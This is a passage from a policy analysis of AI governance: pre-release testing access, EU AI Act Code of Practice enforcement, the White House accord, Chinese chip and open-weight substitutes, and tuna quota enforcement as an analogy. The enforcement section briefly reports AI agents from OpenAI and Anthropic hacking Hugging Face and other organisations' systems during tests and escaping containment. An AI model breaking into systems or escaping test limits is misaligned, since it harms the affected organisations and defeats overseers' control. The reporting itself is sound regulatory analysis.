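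Members also influence what gets tested. Kenya took part in the language exercise, and Kiswahili was one of the ten languages. Ethiopia is outside the network and Amharic was not included, so its government would have to translate the questions and run the tests itself to find out how well the safeguards work for most of its people. It could copy the method for free, but it could not make the other institutes share the work.

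Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh call for a framework centred on the United Nations, in which every state would have a say. The United States and China expect to exchange testing practices with each other, and neither the network nor the UN takes part in those talks.

### Why agreements with developers matter more

A foreign government that wants an unreleased American model needs a developer willing to share it and a US government willing to allow it. Membership of the network guarantees neither. In June the US government cut off access to models that Anthropic wanted to provide. In September Anthropic itself appears to have decided to withhold a model. It released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, though it gave comparable American organisations access, according to a Financial Times report cited in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This was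 reportedly the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. Anthropic has not explained why, and British officials suspected that it was aligning itself with the Trump administration.

AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. Britain's membership of the network was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from Britain's relations with the two companies or the companies' relations with Washington. A lack of testing skill at AISI does not explain it, since Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, considers AISI the more capable of the two government institutes.

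The US government has been securing earlier access for itself. An executive order of 2 June provides for it to receive a voluntary preview of certain models before any other trusted partner, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. After the suspension, Anthropic promised US agencies expanded early access, help from its technical staff during tests, computing power for government research, and quick notification of serious jailbreaks. Foreign members of the network are not entitled to the preview or to anything Anthropic promised.

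Membership might even hurt a government's standing in Washington. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argues that the United States increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. TNW suggests that Washington could therefore see a British-led network of institutes that depend on early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. This is one interpretation of a single decision, and AISI's access to GPT-6 Astra is evidence against it. Still, a network that the United States helped to found has not protected its members from American restrictions.

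The University of Surrey recommends that countries negotiate guarantees of access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. A guarantee from the United States might have protected AISI in June if it applied even when the United States invoked national security. That is the promise an American government would be least willing to make. The guarantee would not have obliged Anthropic to share Mythos 5.1 in September. Britain would have needed a separate commitment from the company for that, or a law making testing a condition of selling the model in Britain.

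The EU has come closer to taking the legal route. Before its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August, a Commission spokesperson said the EU would use them to secure access to Mythos if necessary, IAPP reported. ENISA's tests began the following month, but Anthropic had made its offer in June, so the new powers may have played no part in securing access. ENISA still had no access to Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

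## Developers outside voluntary testing commitments

A company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must follow the AI Act whether or not it has signed the EU Code of Practice. If it refuses to sign, it loses the easiest way to prove that it follows the Act, and possibly some goodwill from the officials who check compliance.

### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. It still listed xAI for only the safety and security chapter. Meta was still absent, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, called it the notable exception among leading Western developers. Neither xAI nor Meta is known to have changed its position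 since. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the largest Chinese developers, have not signed the Code.

The list has become slightly shorter since August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, which all remain. The missing companies may have withdrawn, or the list may have been corrected, but no company is known to have left in protest.

The transparency chapter provides a standard form for describing a model, and the copyright chapter sets out how to respect EU copyright law. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models and requires much more. For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must decide who oversees large-scale risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate.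 They must also give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power.

| | OpenAI | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters signed | All three | Safety and security | None |
| Must follow the AI Act for models on the EU market | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How it shows compliance on transparency and copyright | By following the Code | By other adequate means | By other adequate means |
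| How it shows compliance on safety and security | By following the Code | By following the Code | By other adequate means |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same | The same |

### Showing compliance without the Code

The Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. A signatory can therefore fill in the standard form and explain how it carries out each measure, as OpenAI did for its safety, security and transparency work in July 2026 (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Signing alone does not prove compliance, since a company can sign and then fail to do what it promised.

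A non-signatory has to design its own method and persuade officials that it works. The European Commission expects it to send the AI Office, the department that enforces these rules, a report on how it intends to comply. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests comparing the company's own measures with those in the Code, so Meta may have to study the Code closely even though it refused to sign. This extra work counts towards A in the cost formula. Nobody has published an estimate of it, but it is probably small for a company of Meta's size.

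*EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, warns that the AI Office may send non-signatories more requests for information and ask more often for access to test their models. The reason is that officials already know roughly what a signatory has promised to do. The warning does not show that the AI Office has treated any non-signatory this way.

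Signing the Code may also reduce a fine. When the Commission confirmed the Code in August 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, but it gives no fixed discount. Suppose a signatory would pay €800 million for a breach and a non-signatory would pay €1 billion. If the chance of such a fine is 2%, the lost €200 million discount has an expected cost of €4 million to the non-signatory. Both the discount and the probability are invented, and no real case yet provides either.

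Signatories also belong to a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that joined it. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, officials said developers should use evidence of how people actually use a model when they assess its risks. They also said only exceptional circumstances would justify relying on a "marginal risk" clause, which lets a developer judge a model by how much danger it adds to what other models already pose. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German article on the meeting, says the AI Office published its report on 3 August. A non-signatory could read the main points 17 days after the meeting, but it missed the chance to ask questions or argue for a different reading, which could matter more than the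 delay.

A developer that doesn't sign the Code may avoid some obligations. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and look for weaknesses, but the Code is more specific about using independent testers, so Meta could argue that the Act lets it do the testing itself. However, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told journalists in Lisbon that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If she is right, refusing to sign the Code may not free Meta from outside testing.

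### What the Commission can do

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission text in SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A model a company released in June 2025 can therefore still be in its grace period while one it released that September has to comply. These dates apply to signatories and non-signatories alike.

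Enforcement usually starts with a request for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that if the answers are not enough to judge whether a company complies, the AI Office can itself evaluate the model. Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen said that providing information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

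The Commission can also demand that a developer reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). For a developer that sells widely in Europe, losing that market might cost more than a fine.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion:

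0.03 × €100 billion = €3 billion

The €15 million figure is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A fine of that size could be severe for a small developer, since it equals three-quarters of a €20 million turnover, though the Act requires fines to be proportionate. A company that has broken no safety rule can still be fined for obstructing an investigation by giving misleading answers or refusing officials access to a model.

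### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but that must be too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had reported them on the 26th. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

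Some requests asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others asked about copyright and went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq says more than 30 companies received the copyright requests, whereas The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives that figure for all the requests. A request was a preliminary step and did not mean that the company had broken the law.

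The Commission has not named the recipients of these requests, so it is hard to tell whether non-signatories were treated more harshly. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports Virkkunen's explanation that some developers received no safety request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Signatories have more opportunities for such contact, so signing may have spared some of them a request, but a non-signatory that talked to officials regularly could have avoided one too.

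The Commission's next requests concerned specific incidents. During tests that summer, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three other organisations. By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It sent further questions on 6 November. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and still did not know how many there had been. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) adds that officials asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether newer models were becoming harder to monitor.

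The Commission received OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. As of early December, the Commission had announced no breach, fine or market restriction against a developer under these rules.

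The two companies closest to a formal investigation have both signed the whole Code. Borak's report mentions hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but Meta is not known to have received the same detailed questions. This counts against the prediction that non-signatories will face more scrutiny, but only weakly, because Meta's incident may have been less serious and the Commission may not have disclosed every request.

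It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Some experts therefore think it does not apply, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, but a Commission official argued that it can apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. KultureGeek points out that developers of the most advanced models must also assess risks that arise during development, which supports the Commission's case. If the Act does not apply, all developers face a weaker threat of a fine for such incidents, whether or not they signed.

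The AI Office may struggle to give non-signatories much extra attention. Agence Europe reported that only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Bertuzzi describes the office as short of specialists and trying to use outside scientists and testing firms. He also quotes Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, who fears that the Trump administration will treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. Despite this risk, the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law on competition, according to etailment.

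### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, the American developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with Donald Trump. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

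Meta signed the White House accord after refusing to sign the EU Code, so it does not object to every voluntary commitment. Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code but were not among the six companies at the White House. It is unclear whether they declined or were not invited.

A developer outside the accord faces no stated penalty. It may lose goodwill in Washington, which could matter to a company that needs export licences or government contracts, but no developer is known to have lost either by staying outside. It avoids paying for an auditor and can organise its board as it likes. Since the accord has no legal force, a member could presumably also neglect the auditing and board requirements without being fined, so membership may make little difference.

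The embedded-evaluator pledges are narrower. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed the company to embedding evaluators from outside organisations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" in support, but the post did not commit xAI to doing the same.

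An evaluator working inside a company could spot a dangerous behaviour months before release, when it may be cheaper to fix. A developer that hasn't pledged to admit outside evaluators risks finding the problem later, and customers have only its word that it tested properly. However, it shares less confidential information and avoids delays while evaluators finish their work. Another developer could get the same benefits by hiring evaluators itself, without permission from Anthropic or OpenAI. The two companies' pledges therefore create hardly any benefit that they can withhold from other developers.

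The AI Act gives officials the power to check what developers tell them, whereas these American promises depend largely on each company keeping its word. A company that chooses its own evaluators can also leave some out, as reportedly happened to Britain's institute with Mythos 5.1.

### Evidence of commercial costs

No company is known to have lost a sale because it refused to sign the Code. A European bank choosing a model might prefer a signatory because its documents come in a standard form. But the AI Act requires every provider to give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can do. A customer of a non-signatory should therefore get similar information in a different format.

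Delays are a more plausible cause of lost sales. Bertuzzi expects some advanced models to reach the EU a few weeks later than other markets while developers check compliance. Signatories would face delays too. If a signatory's model arrived four weeks late and a non-signatory's six, refusing the Code would account for only the extra two weeks. No public comparison shows that such a gap exists.

Public procurement could become a larger problem for American developers, whether or not they signed the Code. In June 2026 the Commission proposed measures that would favour European companies in the most sensitive government contracts for cloud computing and AI, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). If the measures become law, OpenAI and Meta could both lose business because they are American, even though OpenAI signed every chapter. Mistral AI might gain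 because it is French. A requirement that bidders sign the Code would be a direct cost of refusing it, but no tender is known to include one.

No insurer is publicly known to have charged a developer a higher premium or refused it a policy because of its position on the Code, the accord or embedded evaluators. Insurers could treat such commitments as a sign of good management, but they would probably care more about whether a developer's models had already hacked someone.

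The effect on investment is also hard to assess. Most of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, so its share price is a poor measure of what investors think of its refusal. A start-up that earns all its money from models would be a better test, particularly if it signed or withdrew between two funding rounds. Even then, investors might have changed their minds because of its latest model or a rise in demand for AI.

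Meta's reputation may have suffered a little. Bertuzzi singled it out as an exception in 2025 and again in 2026, and potential partners may have noticed. But there is no good evidence that customers left or that governments treated Meta worse as a result. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the safety and security chapter, but they still made headlines around the world over the summer's hacking incidents.

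## What outsiders use instead

An outsider that cannot get chips or models from an arrangement's members has four main alternatives: making its own chips, renting computing time abroad, running open-weight models, or buying from a rival coalition. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model without the developer's continuing permission.

All four work better for running existing models than for training one that matches the world's best. A country can download a small model and run it on an ordinary server, as Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of AI chips.

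### Domestic chips

China is the main test of this replacement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips will have the combined computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips that year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output will therefore have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's.

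These figures are uncertain. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* carried an earlier Bloomberg report that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, for 2026. At two dies per chip, that is up to 800,000 chips, about half of Epoch AI's estimate, though Huawei is far behind on either figure.

Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950DT, does half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, but moves data to and from memory about as fast. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the Ascend and $40,000 for Nvidia's much newer B300. At those prices, a dollar spent on the B300 buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic but no more memory speed. Memory speed often matters more when a model is answering users, so Huawei's chips are a better substitute for that work than for training.

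The main limit on production is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. That forecast leaves out chips with slower memory, so it may be too low.

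Huawei's software is also weaker than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. One failure does not prove that training on Huawei chips is impossible, and more use should improve the software. But Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

Legal imports could make up some of the shortage. The think tank IFP (2026) estimated in March that American rules could allow China to import up to a million chips, mostly H200s, and that these would provide about four times as much computing power as the chips China could make this year. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so by Epoch AI's later figures, a million of them would provide only slightly more computing power than Huawei's output.

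### The scale of diversion

Smuggling has given China more computing power than its position outside the American chip supply would suggest. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total computing power. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. A ChinaTalk analyst had earlier estimated the total at 452,000, well within that range.

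Diverted chips reduce the cost of exclusion less than the same number of legally bought chips would, because buyers pay more for them. Epoch AI puts resale prices at perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Suppose a chip is worth $50,000 to a developer and costs $30,000 through legal channels, so the developer gains $20,000 by buying it legally. At a resale price of $45,000, the gain falls to $5,000, so diversion replaces a quarter of the benefit, or s = 0.25 in the cost formula. At $60,000, the developer would lose $10,000 by buying the chip. The supply is also unreliable, because a single investigation can end it.

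### Rented capacity

Renting lets outsiders use chips without owning them. The November 2026 rule limits how much a Chinese company can rent from one data centre without a licence. A company in Ghana or Peru faces no such limit and can rent from an American provider, so renting is often a small state's easiest substitute for owning chips.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much compute Chinese companies rent. A May 2026 post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, put the amount they could be using at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The top of that range is hard to believe, since ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports an estimate of 2.7 million for all the compute available to China, including smuggled chips and Western cloud services. A separate estimate, based on the work Chinese companies need to do, was 2.8 million.

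A customer that rents compute has to trust the provider with its data, and risks losing the service if the provider or its government changes its mind. A bank that loses access might move to another provider within weeks, but a developer halfway through a large training run could lose months. Renting cannot replace a guaranteed supply, and it does little for a government that wants to process secret data on its own territory.

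### Open-weight models

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Most newer estimates put the gap at more than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later estimates for cybersecurity and for spatial reasoning, tested with photos of furniture assembly. Britain's AI Security Institute measured the cybersecurity gap in July, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the gap, previously six to ten months, had shrunk. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that the American testing body CAISI compared Chinese models with leading American ones across five fields.

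| Published | Who measured it | What they compared | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Overall capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Overall capability | 4 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Chinese and US models, five fields | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | AI Security Institute | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
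| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The newer figures come from different tests, so their longer delays do not prove that open-weight models are falling further behind. Public tests may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate it by almost a factor of two. It also warns that outside hosting companies may run open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests. About half a year is a reasonable planning figure, but it is more uncertain than the table suggests.

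For most everyday work, a model that is six months behind is good enough. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models, can do many of the same coding and agent tasks as closed models. But a government that wants to find flaws in its networks before attackers do may not be able to wait for open models to catch up.

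Chinese models cost 60 to 90% less per token than American ones, according to The Decoder, but some use more tokens. *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* (2026), an analysis of the June suspension, reports that GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used 16,000, or 2.6 times as many. At that ratio, a 60% discount per token would disappear (0.4 × 2.6 = 1.04), but with a 90% discount the same work would still cost about a quarter as much.

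An outsider can keep a model it has downloaded, but it needs chips to run that model and cannot make the developer release the next one. Gomes adds that being able to run someone else's model does not give a country the ability to train one for its own languages and institutions.

### US firms and the June suspension

American companies also use Chinese open-weight models, and some reports attribute their turn to these models to the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's newest models. The evidence comes mainly from OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to models from many companies. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reported that use of Chinese models reached 25 trillion tokens in the last week of June, more than double the end-of-May figure. AI Central's *Tug-of-War* linked the suspension to a rise in Chinese models' share of US firms' tokens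 from about 11% to over 30%, with a peak of 46%.

The second claim has the order of events wrong. The Decoder, citing CNBC, reports that the Chinese share had been above 30% every week since 8 February, four months before the government's order of 12 June. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports that US companies' use of Chinese models overtook their use of American ones in March.

The doubling KrASIA reported could still partly reflect the suspension, so the weekly data for June matter more. *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* gives each developer's share from OpenRouter's data. The last column adds up the shares of DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax, Tencent and Z.ai, the developer of GLM.

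| Week in June 2026 | Total tokens | Anthropic | OpenAI and Google | Five Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 13.9% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 11.6% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 12.0% | 67.2% |
| 23–29 | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 11.8% | 65.8% |

Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points after the second week, but the Chinese developers' combined share did not rise. Their volume grew from about 16 trillion tokens in the first week to nearly 20 trillion in the second, which was half over when the order came. It then levelled off at about 21 trillion.

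The launch of a new model, GLM-5.2, better explains the jump in GLM's traffic than the suspension on Friday 12 June does, although the article concludes that GLM took most of Anthropic's lost share. On Monday 15 June, three days after the order, GLM-5.1 processed 50 billion tokens, fewer than its usual 63 billion. Its traffic jumped to 231 billion the next day, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. The article's table also appears to leave out GLM-5.1, which exaggerates GLM's growth by making it start from zero.

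Even if the suspension caused all of Anthropic's loss and every lost customer switched to a Chinese model, the shift would be only about 1 trillion tokens a week (3.1% of 32 trillion), compared with the 21 trillion that Chinese models were already processing. A small effect is unsurprising, since the two suspended models were only three days old.

These weekly figures cover users everywhere, so they could hide a stronger reaction among American companies. Wallstreetcn puts the Chinese share of US firms' tokens at 63% in the first week of July, well above the 46% peak that CNBC reported. There appears to be no public weekly series for US companies alone, so it is unclear whether that share jumped after 12 June. KrASIA's figure of 25 trillion tokens can't be used to tell, because it probably covers more than US firms. It exceeds the 21 trillion that the other count gives for all users that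 week, though the two may count tokens differently.

Chinese models also still led on OpenRouter long after Anthropic's models returned. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the leading Chinese models processed 111 of 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. It was their 30th consecutive week in first place, so the run began around the start of May, before the suspension.

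Price explains the rise better. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said the switch saved millions. According to AI Central, Lindy switched during the suspension, which may have led it to act sooner, but it would have had the same financial reason to switch anyway.

OpenRouter is also a poor guide to American business. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* notes that many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or the large cloud providers and so don't appear in its data. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) gives a broader measure from the payments company Ramp. Among businesses that pay for AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open-weight and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July.

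### Supply from a rival coalition

A state outside the American coalition can turn to China for models, chips, data centres and loans. The models are the easiest to get, because anyone can download them without joining WAICO. *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (García-Herrero, 2026) argues that governments can split the supply of hardware between two blocs but not the supply of models.

China has few AI chips to spare. If it exported a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output, its partners would share the equivalent of 88,000 H100s. Kazakhstan's planned data centre alone would have 100,000 American chips, each probably faster than an H100. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecasts that the shortage will get worse as Chinese demand grows, but warns that large imports of H200s would help China build data centres abroad.

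Chinese supply may be cheap, especially with a state loan, but a government that relies on it could lose American goodwill and become dependent on Beijing instead of Washington. It can get a working AI service this way, but not enough computing power to train a leading model, because China does not have enough for its own developers.

### Large and small outsiders

A large state with its own chip industry can replace more kinds of access than a small state without one, but it may still lose more because it wants more access. In this invented example, V is the value of the access that members withhold, and the small state would not train a leading model even as a member.

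| | Large state | Small state |
|---|---|---|
| Value for running existing models | 40 | 10 |
| Share of that value replaced | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Value for training new leading models | 60 | 0 |
| Share of that value replaced | 0.4 | Not applicable |
| Overall s | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Remaining loss, V(1 − s) | 40 | 2 |

The small state makes no chips, but it can replace a larger share of what it wants (a higher s) because it only wants to run models. If it also wanted to train its own leading model, and assigned that chance a value of 20, it could replace none of that added value. Its overall s would fall to 8/30, or about 0.27, and its loss would rise from 2 to 22. Much of what Malaysia wants is the business of hosting data centres, which no downloaded model can replace.

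The small state's position is also less secure. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips that AI needs. A state without any depends on foreign providers for all but small models. If those providers withdrew and the state could replace only 0.3 of what it wanted instead of 0.8, its loss in the table would rise from 2 to 7. China, by contrast, could keep running models on its own chips.

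For training, the 0.4 given to the large state is a guess, but China's record suggests the true figure is well above zero. Its developers are roughly half a year behind, although only about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. They have used imported, diverted and rented chips as well as domestic ones, and American companies accuse some of them of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. An outsider that relies on distillation has to wait for someone else to build the stronger model.

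Keeping the same share of new AI computing capacity will also get harder. New capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Huawei is nearly doubling the number of chips it makes in 2026, but its share would still shrink unless each chip also became at least a third faster.

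## Enforcement in quota regimes and in AI arrangements

American licensing and the output of Chinese factories limit how many AI chips China has, but China has never agreed to a limit. Fishing nations, oil producers and parties to some environmental treaties have accepted limits on themselves, with very different results. Binding quotas of this kind work in five steps:

1. Members agree on a total quantity and divide it among themselves.
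2. Someone measures how much each member uses.
3. A body authorised by the members compares use with the quota and decides whether a member has breached it.
4. Members apply a consequence, such as a smaller quota the next year.
5. Members decide how to treat outsiders, who have accepted no quota.

A regime can fail at any of these steps. A penalty for overfishing deters nobody if members cannot count the catch, and accurate counts achieve little if boats from outside the regime take the fish that members leave.

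### Atlantic tuna quotas

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) has more than 50 members and carries out all five steps. Its scientists advise on how much of each stock boats can safely catch, and its members then negotiate a total and divide it. In November 2025 they set the limit for bluefin tuna in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean at 48,403 tonnes, nearly 20% more than before, according to the industry association Europêche. The EU's quota rose by only about 17%, from 21,503 to 25,164 tonnes (Agence Europe, *ICCAT increases bluefin tuna catch quotas for EU fleet by 16%*, 2025). The EU had given up part of its share because ICCAT was letting Mauritania, Namibia, Panama and Senegal into the fishery.

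Members report their catches, and ICCAT deducts any catch over a member's limit from a later limit. Under a 1996 rule for bluefin tuna and North Atlantic swordfish, ICCAT deducts 100% of the excess the first time. If a member exceeds its limit in two consecutive management periods, the deduction can rise to at least 125%, and other members may ban imports of that species from the member. NOAA (1996), the US fisheries agency, described import bans as a last resort. ICCAT (2024) still includes the rule in its compendium of measures.

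Suppose a country with a limit of 1,000 tonnes catches 1,100. Its next limit is 900 tonnes. If it then catches 1,000, it has exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes twice in a row, and the following limit is set at least 125 tonnes below the original 1,000, at 875 or less.

Under a 100% deduction, a country that exceeds its quota gives up the same amount of fish later, so the excess catch works like an interest-free loan. A 125% deduction takes back more than the excess, but only if ICCAT detects it. If ICCAT detects 80% of overfishing, the expected deduction is 0.8 × 125% = 100% of the excess, and the country again loses nothing on average. If it detects less than 80%, the country gains on average. This calculation leaves out the threat of an import ban, which could cost the country far more than the excess catch is worth.

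Governments apply the deductions at home. The US National Marine Fisheries Service adjusted the 2025 bluefin quotas for parts of the American fleet because fishers had caught too much in 2024 (NMFS, 2025).

Senegal's case shows how the second step can fail. ICCAT (2025) listed ten participants that had fished for tropical tunas in 2024 without sending the required quarterly reports. Together they caught about 44,500 tonnes, of which Senegal caught 38,783. ICCAT knew the annual total, but without quarterly figures it could not tell during the year whether Senegal was fishing too fast. The EU also complained to the Compliance Committee about members that do not report the results of investigations, and raised Senegal's case.

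ICCAT nevertheless gave Senegal a share of the bluefin fishery that November. Europêche's president objected, citing Senegal's handling of its tropical tuna quota. He had a commercial interest in objecting, since his members had lost part of their share to the newcomers, but Senegal's failure to submit reports is documented. ICCAT may have hoped that a country with a quota to lose would report more carefully.

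### Import bans on countries outside ICCAT

ICCAT has also acted against countries that never accepted a quota. In 1994 it adopted an action plan for bluefin, and the next year it identified Panama as a country whose boats were undermining its rules (ICCAT 1999). Belize and Honduras received similar warnings. Some of the evidence came from importers' documents. Documents up to October 1996 showed that Panama was still exporting significant amounts of bluefin to Japan (ICCAT 1996), so members could learn about these exports without any report from Panama.

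In November 1996 ICCAT's members agreed to ban bluefin imports from all three countries (ICCAT 1996). The ban on Panama would not start until 1 January 1998, which gave its government a year to change course. In the decision on the other two countries (ICCAT 1996), the members asked them to follow ICCAT's conservation rules and provide catch statistics, and explained how they would lift the ban.

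The bans could hurt the three countries because, as NOAA (1997) noted, Japan imported about 90% of the world's bluefin harvest. An American ban alone would have done little, since the United States imported no Atlantic bluefin from them at the time. The advanced chip trade is similarly concentrated, but among sellers rather than buyers.

ICCAT lifted the ban on Panama in 1999. It lifted the one on Honduras in 2001, after Honduras had joined ICCAT and sharply reduced the number of tuna boats on its register (ICCAT 2001). It lifted the ban on Belize in 2002 and credited the country with new laws and better monitoring of its fleet, though some concerns remained (ICCAT 2002). All three countries changed their conduct or their relations with ICCAT after the threat, which suggests the threat worked.

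In 2000 members agreed to ban bigeye tuna from Belize, Cambodia, Honduras, and St Vincent and the Grenadines, according to NOAA (2000). Later bans covered Bolivia, Georgia and Sierra Leone, according to an NMFS document. Because an owner can register a vessel in another country, each ban may have solved the problem in one country while pushing part of the fleet to another.

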